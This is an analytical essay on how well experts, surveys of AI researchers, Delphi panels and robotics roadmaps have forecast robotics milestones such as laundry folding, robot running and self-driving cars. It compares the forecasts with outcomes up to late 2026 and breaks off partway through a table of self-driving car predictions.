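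Waymo provided about 450,000 trips a week in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is rapid growth, but the forecasts are for a share of all trips in a year that hasn't begun. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions that the panel has also held a round on robotics, but it is too recent to provide much of a track record.

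### Weighting experts by their test scores

Someone who can't tell whether to trust specialists or generalists could test each person instead. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way of doing this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before forecasting, each expert answers test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, the expert gives low, middle and high figures that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

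Suppose two roboticists, Carla and Dev, answer 20 questions, such as how many hours a particular robot arm ran before it broke down.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low and middle figures | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Between the middle and high figures | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Dev's ranges are too narrow. They missed the answer six times, when they should have missed it about twice. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get results at least this far from the expected ones:

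$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of answers that fell in row $i$, and $p_i$ is the expected share. The variable $\chi^2_3$ has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge whether counts differ from what they expected. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.22 for Carla and 6.15 for Dev, so their calibration scores are about 0.97 and 0.105.

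Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Carla's information score is 1.0 and Dev's is 1.6, their weights are 0.97 and 0.17, or about 85% and 15% of the total. If she gives a household robot a 20% chance of going on sale by 2035 and he gives it 80%, the combined forecast is 50% with equal weights and 29% with Cooke's. An organiser can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

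Cooke's weights usually do better than equal weights, although the size of their advantage depends on the test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of them when Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and judge the result, which is too easy a test. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the forecasts on the rest, Cooke's weights did better in 26. The resulting ranges were much narrower than those from equal weights but somewhat less well calibrated. In a similar check of 14 earlier studies, Robert Clemen (2008) found that Cooke's weights did better in only nine, which could easily be chance.

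For robotics timelines, the main difficulty would be finding suitable test questions. An organiser could ask about unpublished failure rates or trials due to finish next month, but an expert who does well on those may still be poor at predicting events ten years away. Past launch dates are closer to the subject, but a builder may remember them, in which case the question would test memory instead of judgement.

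## Surveys of AI researchers, roboticists and the public

Surveys reach far more specialists than forecasting tournaments do, and some have asked about robots. But respondents usually answer once, in a few minutes, and nobody tells them later how accurate they were. Someone else has to check the answers years afterwards, and only a handful of forecasts about robots have been checked.

### Walsh's three groups

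For his paper *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh put the same questions to 849 roboticists, AI researchers and members of the public in early 2017. The 101 robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference in 2016 or were Fellows of an engineering society for robotics. The 200 AI experts had published at one of two major AI conferences, in 2011 or 2015. The other 548 respondents were readers of The Conversation, a news website that draws on university researchers, who followed a link in an article about a program that beat top poker players.

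Walsh asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He also listed 70 occupations and asked which were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades.

| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance (median answer) | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% chance | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
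| 90% chance | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 (average) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |

The roboticists and the AI researchers barely differed. The gap of two occupations could easily be chance, and the gap of four years is even weaker evidence of a difference. Respondents had to pick from a short list of dates, and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between them. Both groups' 50% medians fall between 2050 and 2075, which were consecutive options on the list. The 90% medians are even less reliable, because the last date on the list was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never".

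The readers, however, expected such machines to arrive more than two decades earlier than either group of experts did. They also thought more jobs were in danger. A third of them expected electrical engineers' jobs to be automated within two decades, compared with 6% of the experts.

These readers were unrepresentative of the public, since at least 85% of The Conversation's readers have a degree and the respondents had just read about a machine beating people at poker. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* also notes that the averages for occupations cover only 473 of the 548 readers, for no stated reason.

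### Why later dates are not yet better dates

Walsh concluded that public expectations might need dampening. That would follow if the experts were right, but nobody can tell yet whether they are. The readers gave such a machine only a 10% chance of existing by 2026, so its absence then would be very weak evidence against their forecast. The answers about occupations can't be checked until about 2037, and even then people may argue over them, because an occupation can be "at risk" for decades without disappearing.

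The experts may have given later dates because they knew about obstacles the readers had never heard of. They may also have judged the future by the methods they were using in 2017. Walsh's results fit the two explanations equally well.

In some newer surveys, the people closer to the technology expect it sooner. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. This comes closer than Walsh's survey to comparing builders with the public, because some of those staff build language models. But many don't, and all of them chose to work at an AI company. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did. Neither result concerns robots,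 but they show that specialists don't always give later dates than outsiders.

Forecasts also depend on which specialists answer. Walsh took his question about professions from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median date its 170 respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040, about the same as Walsh's readers gave and two decades earlier than his experts did. The largest group in the earlier survey was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence. They had a higher response rate (64%, compared with 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates than the others, as one would expect if optimists choose the field.

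### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly claimed that experts and non-experts give similar dates for human-level AI. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. They assigned a single date to each of the 95, then compared the 62 made by "experts" with the 33 made by "non-experts".

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the published data had no column for whether each person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date, with entries such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" appeared on 62 predictions and seems to have meant either that an expert had given a date without explaining it or that a non-expert had relied on experts.

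An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. These repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data, but other people were in the wrong group too. Sotala suggested that someone must have misread the column.

The mistake affects only some of the paper's findings. The predictions still contradict one another badly, and many still give dates a similar number of years ahead. After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions into four groups and counted how many fell 10 to 25 years ahead.

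| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups seem to differ, although some contain very few predictions. Grace didn't have time to repeat the original comparison with everyone correctly labelled. Because of the error, that comparison is no longer evidence that experts and non-experts give the same dates, but this doesn't show that experts' dates are more accurate.

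### Scoring the 2016 survey

The best evidence on robots comes from a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, who invited 1,634 machine learning researchers and received 352 responses. They asked about 32 narrow tasks, three of which needed a robot: folding laundry, running a race and assembling LEGO. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so only 30 people answered about laundry, 28 about running and 35 about LEGO.

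Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in March of that year. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to demonstrate a task, so Levermore compared forecasts for the first five and a half years with what laboratories had publicly achieved after six and a half.

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought anything from 7 to 15 was defensible. The researchers' median answers implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, and he tested whether different dates would have done better.

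| Forecasts scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Dates as the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the dates 1.5 times later.) The researchers had no strong overall bias in either direction. They also knew something about which tasks would come first, since shuffling the dates made the score much worse.

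A score of 0.21 is still not impressive. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks but gave every one of them a 31% chance would have scored

$$\frac{10}{32} \times \frac{22}{32} \approx 0.215$$

That person would have needed to know in advance how many tasks AI would accomplish, which is a large advantage. Levermore also scored the researchers a little harshly. If the median answers were 10% by year five and 50% by year ten, he scored the forecast as 10% rather than working out a figure for five and a half years.

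Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The evidence for robotics was thin, because only the laundry forecast had passed the researchers' 50% date. Their 50% dates for running and LEGO were still more than three years away. His method treated those two forecasts as 10% probabilities, and they scored very well because neither event had happened.

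### A more favourable reading

The blogger Scott Alexander was far more impressed by the same survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he called its accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, the dates by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of achieving a task were too early for six tasks and too late for six others. Only one task, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, remained unachieved after the date by which they had given it a 90% chance.

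Alexander and Levermore agreed about almost all the facts. They differed most clearly on the high-school history essay, which Alexander counted as met in 2023, exactly when the researchers had predicted, and Levermore counted as unmet. They reached different conclusions mainly because they measured different things. Alexander asked whether the predicted dates tended to be too early or too late, and whether events fell within the researchers' ranges, which were often wide, such as 5 to 20 years. The Brier score also penalized the researchers for giving low probabilities to six of the ten tasks that Levermore judged met.

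Alexander also counted too soon for his even split between early and late tasks to show a lack of bias. All six tasks achieved early had been predicted for 2026. Nine others predicted for that year had not been achieved when he wrote, but they could not yet count as late. The errors also differed by field, since the early tasks were mostly in language and code, while the late ones included several games and laundry.

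Alexander did not praise the next survey, in which AI Impacts put the same questions to a new sample of researchers in 2022. Within about a year, by his count, AI had accomplished nine of the tasks, all earlier than the new median dates. It had already accomplished some of them when the researchers answered. The order in which the researchers expected AI to accomplish the tasks had almost no relationship to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

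### The three robot tasks in late 2026

All three of the 50% dates have now passed. The table uses the medians that Levermore scored.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Date that implies | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 5.5 years | End of 2021 | Missed |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets | 10 years | Mid-2026 | Probably met in April 2026 |
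| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 years | Mid-2026 | Open until mid-2027 |

Humanoid robots became much faster runners within a year. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025, when 21 robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. On 19 April 2026, Flash, a robot made by the phone company Honor, covered the same distance in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while steering itself. The men's world record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026).

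The survey asked about a different event, in which a robot would have to "beat the fastest human runners" over 5 kilometres. But at its average speed Flash would have finished 5 km in just under 12 minutes, and the fastest men take more than twelve and a half. In August 2026 another robot ran 100 metres in 9.32 seconds, beating the human record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Days later another ran it in 8.86, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

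Flash didn't race the record holder, who had set his time in Lisbon the month before, and the human runners in Beijing were on a parallel track. It also crashed into a railing just before the finish and needed help to get up, according to Jacobs (2026) in *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record*, so a strict judge might disqualify it.

Remote control could have caused a further dispute, because the survey's wording mentions only a "bipedal robot body" although it was asking about AI. *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (Bell, 2026) reports that about 60% of the robots had human operators, and that a remote-controlled robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The organisers gave the title to Flash because their scoring favoured robots that ran by themselves. Flash also beat the human record, so the answer to the survey question is the same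 whether or not remote-controlled robots count.

None of these objections shows that the task is unmet, because it only had to be feasible. If a company's robot can run 21 km faster than any human, the company could surely arrange a 5 km race. Under the one-year rule, the task may have become feasible as early as spring 2025, about a year before Flash's run. That spring, Shine's *Ready, set, robot! Beijing hosts world's first humanoid half marathon* quoted Xiong Youjun, who heads a humanoid robot centre in Beijing, as saying that true racing between robots and people "remains distant". He gave no date, so nobody can score the remark, but it suggests that people who work on robots can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

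For laundry, by contrast, the 50% date has clearly passed without success. Rivière and Denain report that robots still took about five times as long as people in February 2026. The median researcher also gave a 90% chance of success by mid-2026. Under the one-year rule that forecast stays open until mid-2027, but a robot would have to become several times faster in little more than a year for it to come true.

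Progress in general AI may not make robots much better at handling cloth. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested leading general-purpose AI models on 500 simulated robot tasks, and the four strongest all failed to fold a towel in half. One folded it diagonally and another crumpled it. The better two of the four outscored the other two by 35 to 38 percentage points at assembly and at picking things up, but by only 3 points on cloth. These models were not built for laundry, and real robots already fold towels for paying customers, so the test doesn't measure the state of laundry robots. But it does give forecasters a reason to doubt that every robot skill will improve as fast as chatbots have.

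The LEGO milestone is the hardest of the three to judge. Levermore and Alexander both counted it as unmet in 2023. The simulated tests are encouraging about assembly in general, but the milestone requires building "any LEGO set" from its instructions with "non-specialized robotics hardware". A robot that builds one small set would not qualify, nor would a machine designed to handle LEGO bricks. Under the one-year rule, laboratories have until mid-2027 to show that the task was feasible in time.

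The researchers seem to have got the order wrong. Their 2016 answers, as combined by Grace and colleagues, put laundry first at 5.6 years, LEGO second at 8.4 and running last at 11.8. Robots managed running before laundry, and probably before LEGO. Clothes and bricks need careful handling, while a runner mostly has to keep its balance on a road, so someone who builds robots might have ranked the tasks better. But running also attracted more than 100 teams to a single race in 2026, and that much effort is hard to predict from knowledge of the task alone.

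### Who was asked about what

These surveys can't show whether builders would have predicted better, because neither asked roboticists about robots. Grace and colleagues asked about laundry and running, but most of their respondents were adjacent experts, and 82% worked in universities. Walsh's 101 roboticists must have included many builders, but he asked them about computers doing most human professions. Building robot arms doesn't make someone an expert on when a machine could replace an economist, so they were adjacent experts on that question too.

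In 2016, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task. Where they had studied mattered far more. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia predicted a 50% chance of this within 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America predicted a 50% chance within 74 years. Unless one group knew something the other didn't, these forecasts depend heavily on something other than technical knowledge.

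### How the dates moved in later surveys

In 2022 the researchers pushed all three robot tasks further into the future. Alexander's figures show the 50% dates from each survey.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 |
| Run 5 km | 2026 | 2032 |
| Assemble LEGO | 2026 | 2027 |

The researchers surveyed in 2022 put laundry about five years away, as those surveyed in 2016 had, although more than five years had passed. Both groups put running ten years away. If Flash's run counts, the 2016 forecast for running was almost exactly right and the 2022 forecast was about six years too late, even though the later group had seen more of the evidence.

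Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right. An answer of about six years may mean little more than that a problem is hard but people are making progress, no matter when they are asked. Across all 32 tasks, the median predicted date moved three years later in the six years between surveys, about halfway between staying the same and staying the same number of years away. The cluster of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found at 15 to 25 years away could have a similar cause.

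In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, and published the full results in 2025. The predicted dates for the 32 repeated tasks were on average a year earlier than in 2022, but 15 of the 18 tasks compared with 2016 had later dates than they did then. The researchers again expected laundry first, then LEGO, then running, all within ten years. They expected a new task, wiring a house, to be more than ten years away.

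AI Impacts took its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast dates for AI in general again moved earlier. Researchers now gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

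Between 2016 and 2022, the general date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the laundry date moved more than five years later. Bringing the robot dates forward by the same five years would therefore be a mistake.

### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can shift the answer by decades. AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half say how likely the milestone is within a fixed time, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but researchers typically forecast later dates when the survey fixes the years. In 2023, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years under the first wording and within 34 years under the second.

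The wording of the question affects forecasts for narrow tasks too. In 2016, researchers asked to name the year when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty pop song chose one ten years away, while those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. But when Levermore compared the two wordings for ten tasks, asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for only five. It made no difference for three and produced earlier forecasts for two.

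Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the forecasts from both. Levermore used only the answers in which researchers named the years. This helps explain why the median forecast for the running task is 11.8 years in the original paper and 10 years in Levermore's.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks has an even larger effect. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but put the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that the survey asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before it asked about all occupations.

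Researchers can also give the same date for very different events. Walsh's AI experts expected a computer to match a typical person in most professions by 2061. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave the same year for a much harder achievement, machines that would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Walsh worded his questions the same way for all three groups, so wording alone can't explain why his readers expected machines sooner than his experts. When forecasts come from separate interviews or surveys, different wording could create an apparent gap. If one journalist asks a roboticist how likely a household robot is within ten years, and another asks an enthusiast for the year when the chance reaches 50%, the roboticist and the enthusiast could appear to disagree by years even if they hold the same view.

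## Foresight panels and robotics roadmaps

Researchers in those surveys answered once and never saw their colleagues' answers. Governments planning decades ahead often use the *Delphi method* instead, in which an organiser collects anonymous forecasts from a panel of experts, shows everyone a summary and asks the same questions again. The anonymity prevents a professor's fame from pulling the panel towards her date. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the average of the final round as the group's judgement.

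Suppose five panellists expect a bed-making robot in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2060. The organiser reports the middle answer, 2035. In the second round, the earliest panellist moves to 2033, the latest moves to 2045, and the others don't change their answers. The range has shrunk from 30 years to 13 and the middle answer is still 2035, but nobody has learned anything new about when the robot will arrive. If the panellist who said 2060 knew of an obstacle that the others had missed, the panel's forecasts now agree more but reflect that obstacle less.

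Japan has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971. In the tenth, repeating the questions brought the experts' predicted dates closer together and made them two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics, according to Yokoo and Koshiba in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. But a panel can agree on a wrong date, as in the sixth survey, when experts expected scientists to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo (2011) thinks that reporting the median answer can hide a farsighted minority, in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

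### Optimism rises with expertise

Panellists often rate their own knowledge of each topic, so researchers can compare the people closest to a technology with others on the same panel who know it less well. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, made this comparison for a German Delphi from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The Austrian exercise covered seven fields of technology and normally looked fifteen years ahead, according to ITAS's *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003).

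The more panellists claimed to know about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who gave their own knowledge the top rating, people working in business were more optimistic than academics or civil servants. The business panellists were especially optimistic that the innovation would be realised, that it was really new and that someone could take the lead in commercialising it.

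Tichy attributes top experts' optimism to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an idea into practice and get people to adopt it. The optimism was also stronger for the least pioneering innovations. This is some evidence against the idea that builders' experience helps most in the later stages, when little remains to be invented, since Tichy's experts seem to have been most optimistic about those stages.

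However, the more optimistic group can still be the more accurate one. If the top experts predict a machine for 2006, everyone else predicts 2010, and it arrives in 2005, the experts made the better forecast. Most of the Austrian forecasts still had years to run when Tichy wrote, so they couldn't yet be checked. He calls the experts' optimism a bias, and he may be right, but comparing the groups shows only that people closer to a technology expected more of it.

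People who rate themselves as experts also may not build robots. A professor who has read the research on robot hands or a sales director might choose the top rating. Tichy still considers self-rating a suitable way to choose experts, but he wants panels to mix top specialists with people who know less.

### Japan checks its old forecasts

Japan's surveys are old enough for their forecasts to be checked. For the ninth survey, panels of experts judged whether each topic in the first five had been fully realised, partially realised or not realised. Yokoo reports that about 70% had been at least partially realised.

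That figure depends heavily on counting partially realized forecasts. The Institute for Future Engineering's (未来工学研究所) *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the realization rates as of about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
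| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys looked up to thirty years ahead, so some topics weren't yet due when they were assessed after twenty years. But the assessors could also be generous. Experts in 1992 had expected artificial intelligence that mimics human thought in 2017, and assessors judged both this and space tourism around the earth partially realised by the end of 2009.

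The 70% figure is also weak evidence about timing, because the assessors didn't compare forecast years with actual ones. They often couldn't tell exactly when a forecast had come true. A development forecast for 1985 that happened in 2005 therefore counts as a success.

Yokoo shows how the forecast dates for some unfinished topics moved. In 1977 experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. Later surveys gave two dates each because the topic appeared in two fields. The 1982 survey gave 1999 and 2003, the 1987 survey 2002 and 2005, and the 1992 survey 2007 and 2011. Every forecast was 15 to 21 years ahead, much as laundry-folding robots stayed about five years away in the surveys of machine learning researchers. The forecast date for citywide traffic control also slipped, from 1983 to 2003.

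There is no separate result for robotics. Information and communication technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did badly. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, but cost was also a major reason in transport. For about 30% of the failed topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, a different technology had taken over the job.

According to NISTEP, the institute that runs the exercise, the eighth survey asked when each technology would work and when society would use it. *A proposal of a new foresight platform considering of sustainable development goals* lists a robotics topic, robots that inspect dangerous or expensive structures, with forecasts of 2020 for the technology and 2025 for real use. That five-year gap is short compared with Waymo's fifteen years, though inspecting a bridge is a narrower job than driving a taxi.

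### A roadmap written by roboticists

In May 2009, leading roboticists in the United States published their own goals in CRA's *A Roadmap for US Robotics*. Henrik Christensen led the group, which included Matt Mason, an expert on robot manipulation, and Sebastian Thrun, who had built self-driving cars. The roadmap drew on about 140 experts from industry, universities and federal laboratories, so it comes closer to a builders' forecast than any of the surveys.

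The roadmap was also a request for money. CRA's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009) said that robots could become as common as computers in American life within a decade, and urged Congress to spend more on them. A roadmap goal is therefore partly a forecast, partly a target and partly a bid for funding, and the people who set it may have assumed funding that never came. The roadmap did lead to some funding through a federal programme, the National Robotics Initiative, in 2011.

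The goals were for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, and all three dates have passed. The table uses wording reproduced in Foresight Institute's *CCC / CRA Robotics Roadmap*.

| What robots would be able to do | Due | Result by stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drive in "any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads" | 2014 | Missed; companies had test cars but no driverless service |
| Drive "in any city and on unpaved roads", as safely as an average human-driven car | 2019 | Missed as a reliable prototype |
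| Drive in "any environment in which humans can drive" | 2024 | Missed; driverless taxis were on sale, but only in limited areas |
| Handle factory objects with hands whose touch sensing approaches human density | 2024 | Probably missed as a reliable prototype |

The driving goals are the easiest to judge. According to the encyclopaedia article *Self-driving car*, Waymo first offered driverless taxi rides in 2020, and no system could drive itself everywhere as of late 2025. The roadmap's goals required only the capability, so slow sales or regulators alone can't explain the misses.

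Some of the specific requirements were easier to meet than the headline goals. The 2014 goal included getting through a construction zone, but also parallel parking, which some cars could already do in 2009. The 2024 goal was for robots to drive more safely than a person with less than a year's driving experience, which looks like a lower standard than the 2019 goal.

The goal for robot hands specified the means as well as the result. Roboticists in 2009 had reason to think dexterity required dense touch sensing, but the robots that surprised Holson did some delicate tasks using only cameras. The roadmap may have been too optimistic about touch sensors and too pessimistic about managing without them.

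The closest forecast for home assistance is less precise. A summary by myForesight, apparently of the roadmap's 2013 edition, put service and home robots with "full-scale, general autonomous functionality" 10 to 15 years away, or between 2023 and 2028 if counted from 2013. No such robot is on sale yet, and the laundry machines that people can order do only one chore. For the forecast to be right, robots with general autonomy would have to arrive within the next two years.

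The roadmap is evidence that roboticists set their dates for autonomous driving too early, but it can't show that outsiders would have done better, because no outsiders set goals for the same dates.

### What later editions did with the goals

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) drew on more than 160 people and set new goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. It also predicted that robots would become as common as computers "over the next decades", whereas the 2009 announcement described their potential to do so within the next decade.

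Some of the 2013 goals repeated 2009 goals with later dates. *Robotic Hand Technologies and Performance Benchmarking*, from the American standards agency NIST, quotes a 2013 five-year goal for simple hands that matches the 2009 wording, but the due date had moved from 2014 to 2018. The ten-year goal became slightly easier. In 2009 it called for hands with "tens of" independent joints, while the version NIST quotes elsewhere has "ten or more".

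The target date for self-driving cars also slipped. Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* quotes the 2016 edition as predicting, within a decade, cars able to drive in any city and on unpaved roads. That repeats the ten-year goal from 2009, with a target date seven years later. The 2016 version also added requirements that cars handle other vehicles' breakdowns and reach a safe state if a sensor failed.

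Yet the people who revised the roadmap in 2016 thought self-driving cars had far outpaced the 2013 predictions, according to UC San Diego. Christensen, who led every edition up to 2020, told an audience that children born in 2016 would never have to learn to drive. He could still be right, since those children don't turn sixteen until 2032.

Later editions did review past progress. The Computing Community Consortium, which sponsored the 2020 edition, says contributors reviewed the 2016 roadmap and assessed progress before updating it. The summary of the 2024 edition, by the Computing Community Consortium (2024) and its partners, looks back over all fifteen years, but it opens with the country's rank in adopting industrial robots, which had fallen from fourth to tenth. That rank doesn't show whether the roadmap's technical goals were met, since a country can slip in adoption even if its robots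 meet all of them.

### Large sets of forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), who scored technology forecasts in bulk, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast made in 2009 would therefore succeed if the event happened between 2016 and 2022. The roadmap's ten-year driving goal fails even this test, but the fifteen-year goal could still be met until late 2028.

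By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Kott and Perconti (2018) report these figures in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, but their own result was much more favourable. The 81 forecasts they collected from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had an average accuracy of 0.76, on a scale where 1 means entirely true.

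The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think tank report, a policy analyst's book, an army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. The writers were mostly observers, though some of the ideas may have come from engineers. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether the forecasts had come true, with at least four assessing each statement. A forecast counted as true if, in any developed country, a tested system existed, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

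The 0.76 and 14% figures come from different scoring rules, so the gap between them doesn't show that these observers were five times better than other forecasters. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a device would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that prediction as true, but under the 30% rule the device arrived more than seven years too early. They also gave partial credit, and some of the predictions were easy, such as "computers will be widely used on the battlefield".

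The kind of technology made a clear difference.

| Kind of forecast | Statements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Information (sensing, networks, command, cyber) | 38 | 0.87 |
| Physical (weapons, protection, vehicles) | 43 | 0.65 |

Kott and Perconti cite a similar result from Albright (2002), who checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggested that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Robots also rely on computers, but they need motors, hands and bodies too, so their progress may be harder to predict than that of software.

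Robotics had no category of its own, but two of the physical forecasts were for an unmanned tank or gun and a robotic scout vehicle. The assessors' published scores for these average 0.84 and 0.89, better than the physical group as a whole. Two examples are too few to establish that robots are easier to predict, and a person could still steer an unmanned vehicle by remote control.

### Scorers who knew the outcome

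The assessors in these studies knew what had happened when they read the forecasts. Scoring a forecast requires knowing the result, so this is a problem only when the wording is open to interpretation. An assessor who knows that a half-working system exists may decide that the forecaster meant something like it. Kott and Perconti admit that their assessors had to guess what forecasters meant by vague statements. They also removed caveats, turning "it is possible that X will exist" into "X will exist", which could make a cautious forecaster look bolder or more wrong than he was.

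Using several independent assessors reduces errors from careless reading, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. The same pool of assessors judged both information and physical technology forecasts, so hindsight could have caused the gap between the two only if information forecasts were easier to read generously. Some probably were, because it is easier to argue that "dissimilar networks" have connected than that a hovering combat vehicle exists.

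When the Institute for Future Engineering (2023) later checked Japan's surveys from the 1990s, it looked for published evidence behind each topic judged realised and sent topics with no objective answer to a network of experts. A stricter test would mix the real forecasts with plausible invented ones, without telling the assessors which were real. If the invented forecasts also scored 0.76, that score would not be evidence of forecasting skill.

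Hindsight matters least for the roadmap's driving goals, which were for cars that could drive in any city. A taxi service confined to a few areas doesn't meet those goals, even on a generous reading.

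## Self-driving cars

Engineers, executives and analysts have probably predicted more dates for self-driving cars than for any other robot, and most of those dates have passed. The first forecasts followed rapid progress. In 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than eight miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won. In 2007 a Carnegie Mellon team, with Chris Urmson as its technical director, won a race through mock city streets. Thrun started Google's self-driving project in 2009, and Urmson later ran it. The project became the company Waymo in 2016.

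### Twelve dated forecasts

| Who and when | Role | Claim | Target date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US robotics roadmap group, including Thrun, 2009 | Builders and adjacent experts | Cars drive in any city as safely as an average human-driven car | 2019 | Missed |
| Sergey Brin, 2012 | Google co-founder | "Ordinary people" can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Met only with a safety driver |
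| Nissan, 2013 | Carmaker | Several self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | Missed |
| IHS Automotive, 2014 | Analysts | Almost 230,000 self-driving cars sold a year | 2025 | Missed |
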